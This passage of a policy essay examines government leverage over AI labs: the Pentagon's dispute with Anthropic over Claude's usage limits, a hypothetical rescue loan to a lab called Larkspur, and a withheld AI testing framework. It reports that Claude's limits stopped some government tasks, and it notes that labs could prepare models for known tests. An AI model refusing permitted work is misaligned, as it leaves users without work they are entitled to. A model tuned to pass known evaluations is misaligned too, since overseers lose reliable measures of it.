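The Pentagon needs to know that its tools will work in a war, because a commander can't stop to negotiate with a supplier. According to the appeals court, the limits Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation already under way.

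The Pentagon also cannot inspect a model as it would a radio. Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that this is impossible, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court's majority accepted that Claude might be misused but held that the President and the Secretary of War must "determine how best to balance the competing risks."

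The factual basis for this looks weaker in Judge Lin's account. The refusals she discussed came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the military operation.

Still, the Pentagon had a good reason not to buy a product with restrictions it didn't want, and Judge Lin agreed that it could choose its suppliers. But that doesn't explain why a company that sells office software to the military should have to stop using Claude in its own marketing department. A ban that broad looks more like an attempt to make Anthropic give in, or to punish it for refusing.

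### How officials could use a rescue agreement as leverage

Officials could pressure Larkspur in more ways than the Pentagon could pressure Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers and investors, while Larkspur needs the next $5 billion.

Suppose Larkspur also prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wants the restriction removed. Larkspur has meanwhile asked the monitoring agencies to approve a safe and profitable contract in Europe. The agencies could keep asking for more information until Larkspur gave in on surveillance. Officials wouldn't need to threaten anyone openly, and Larkspur would have trouble proving the two matters were connected. The draft clause's rule that silence is not approval protects the weights when an agency is too overworked to respond, but it also lets officials pressure Larkspur by delaying a decision.

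The agreement could reduce this risk by stating that the agencies may use their powers only to protect the weights and prevent dangerous transfers. It could also require the agencies to explain refusals in writing, and allow Larkspur to take a request they haven't answered on time to a judge or an arbitrator with a security clearance. A narrow purpose would make it harder for officials to respond to an unforeseen threat, but they could ask Larkspur or Congress for an amendment.

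Taxpayers who lend $50 billion may well be entitled to decide how the government uses the model. If so, the government should ask for that right in the loan negotiations, where Larkspur can see the loan's conditions before it accepts, rather than obtain it later through a security clause written for another purpose.

Courts might not provide much protection. If the September ruling survives, a judge may treat Larkspur's refusal as an ordinary contract dispute and defer to officials on security. Judge Lin's ruling would give the lab a better chance, but she had public posts by the President and the Secretary of War as evidence of their motives, and more discreet officials would leave less evidence.

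### The unpublished framework for testing models

An outsider could judge whether officials were using their powers fairly only by seeing the rules. The government's recent record on this is poor.

In June 2026, the President ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government early access to their most advanced models. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies that had read it were the large ones, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

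The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the AI framework's text and for records identifying its legal authority, then sued. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The withheld records include the seven-page framework.

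A company that knows exactly how the government will test its model can prepare the model for the test, which is a good reason to keep some of this secret. But that reason applies mainly to the tests, and much less to the rules on who has to take part, what officials may demand and which law allows them to demand it.

The Commerce Department's testing centre has become less open too. In June, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If officials withheld information about Larkspur in the same way, the public might not know whether they refused a sale because it endangered the weights, because of a quarrel over surveillance or to favour a competitor.

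Congress could find out more through hearings and subpoenas. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and WilmerHale expects them to use these powers from January to examine whether political pressure influenced export decisions and whether the testing centre is still independent. (One author of the firm's alert also worked on Anthropic's briefs against the Pentagon.) Congressional oversight is strongest when the President's opponents control Congress, so a rescue agreement shouldn't rely on it.

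The agreement could require the government to publish its text, apart from the technical details of the lab's defences, as Team Telecom did with Google's cable agreement. The government could also publish each waiver, with the reasons and the name of the official who signed it. A Treasury official who wanted to excuse a breach to protect the loan would then have to defend the decision in public.
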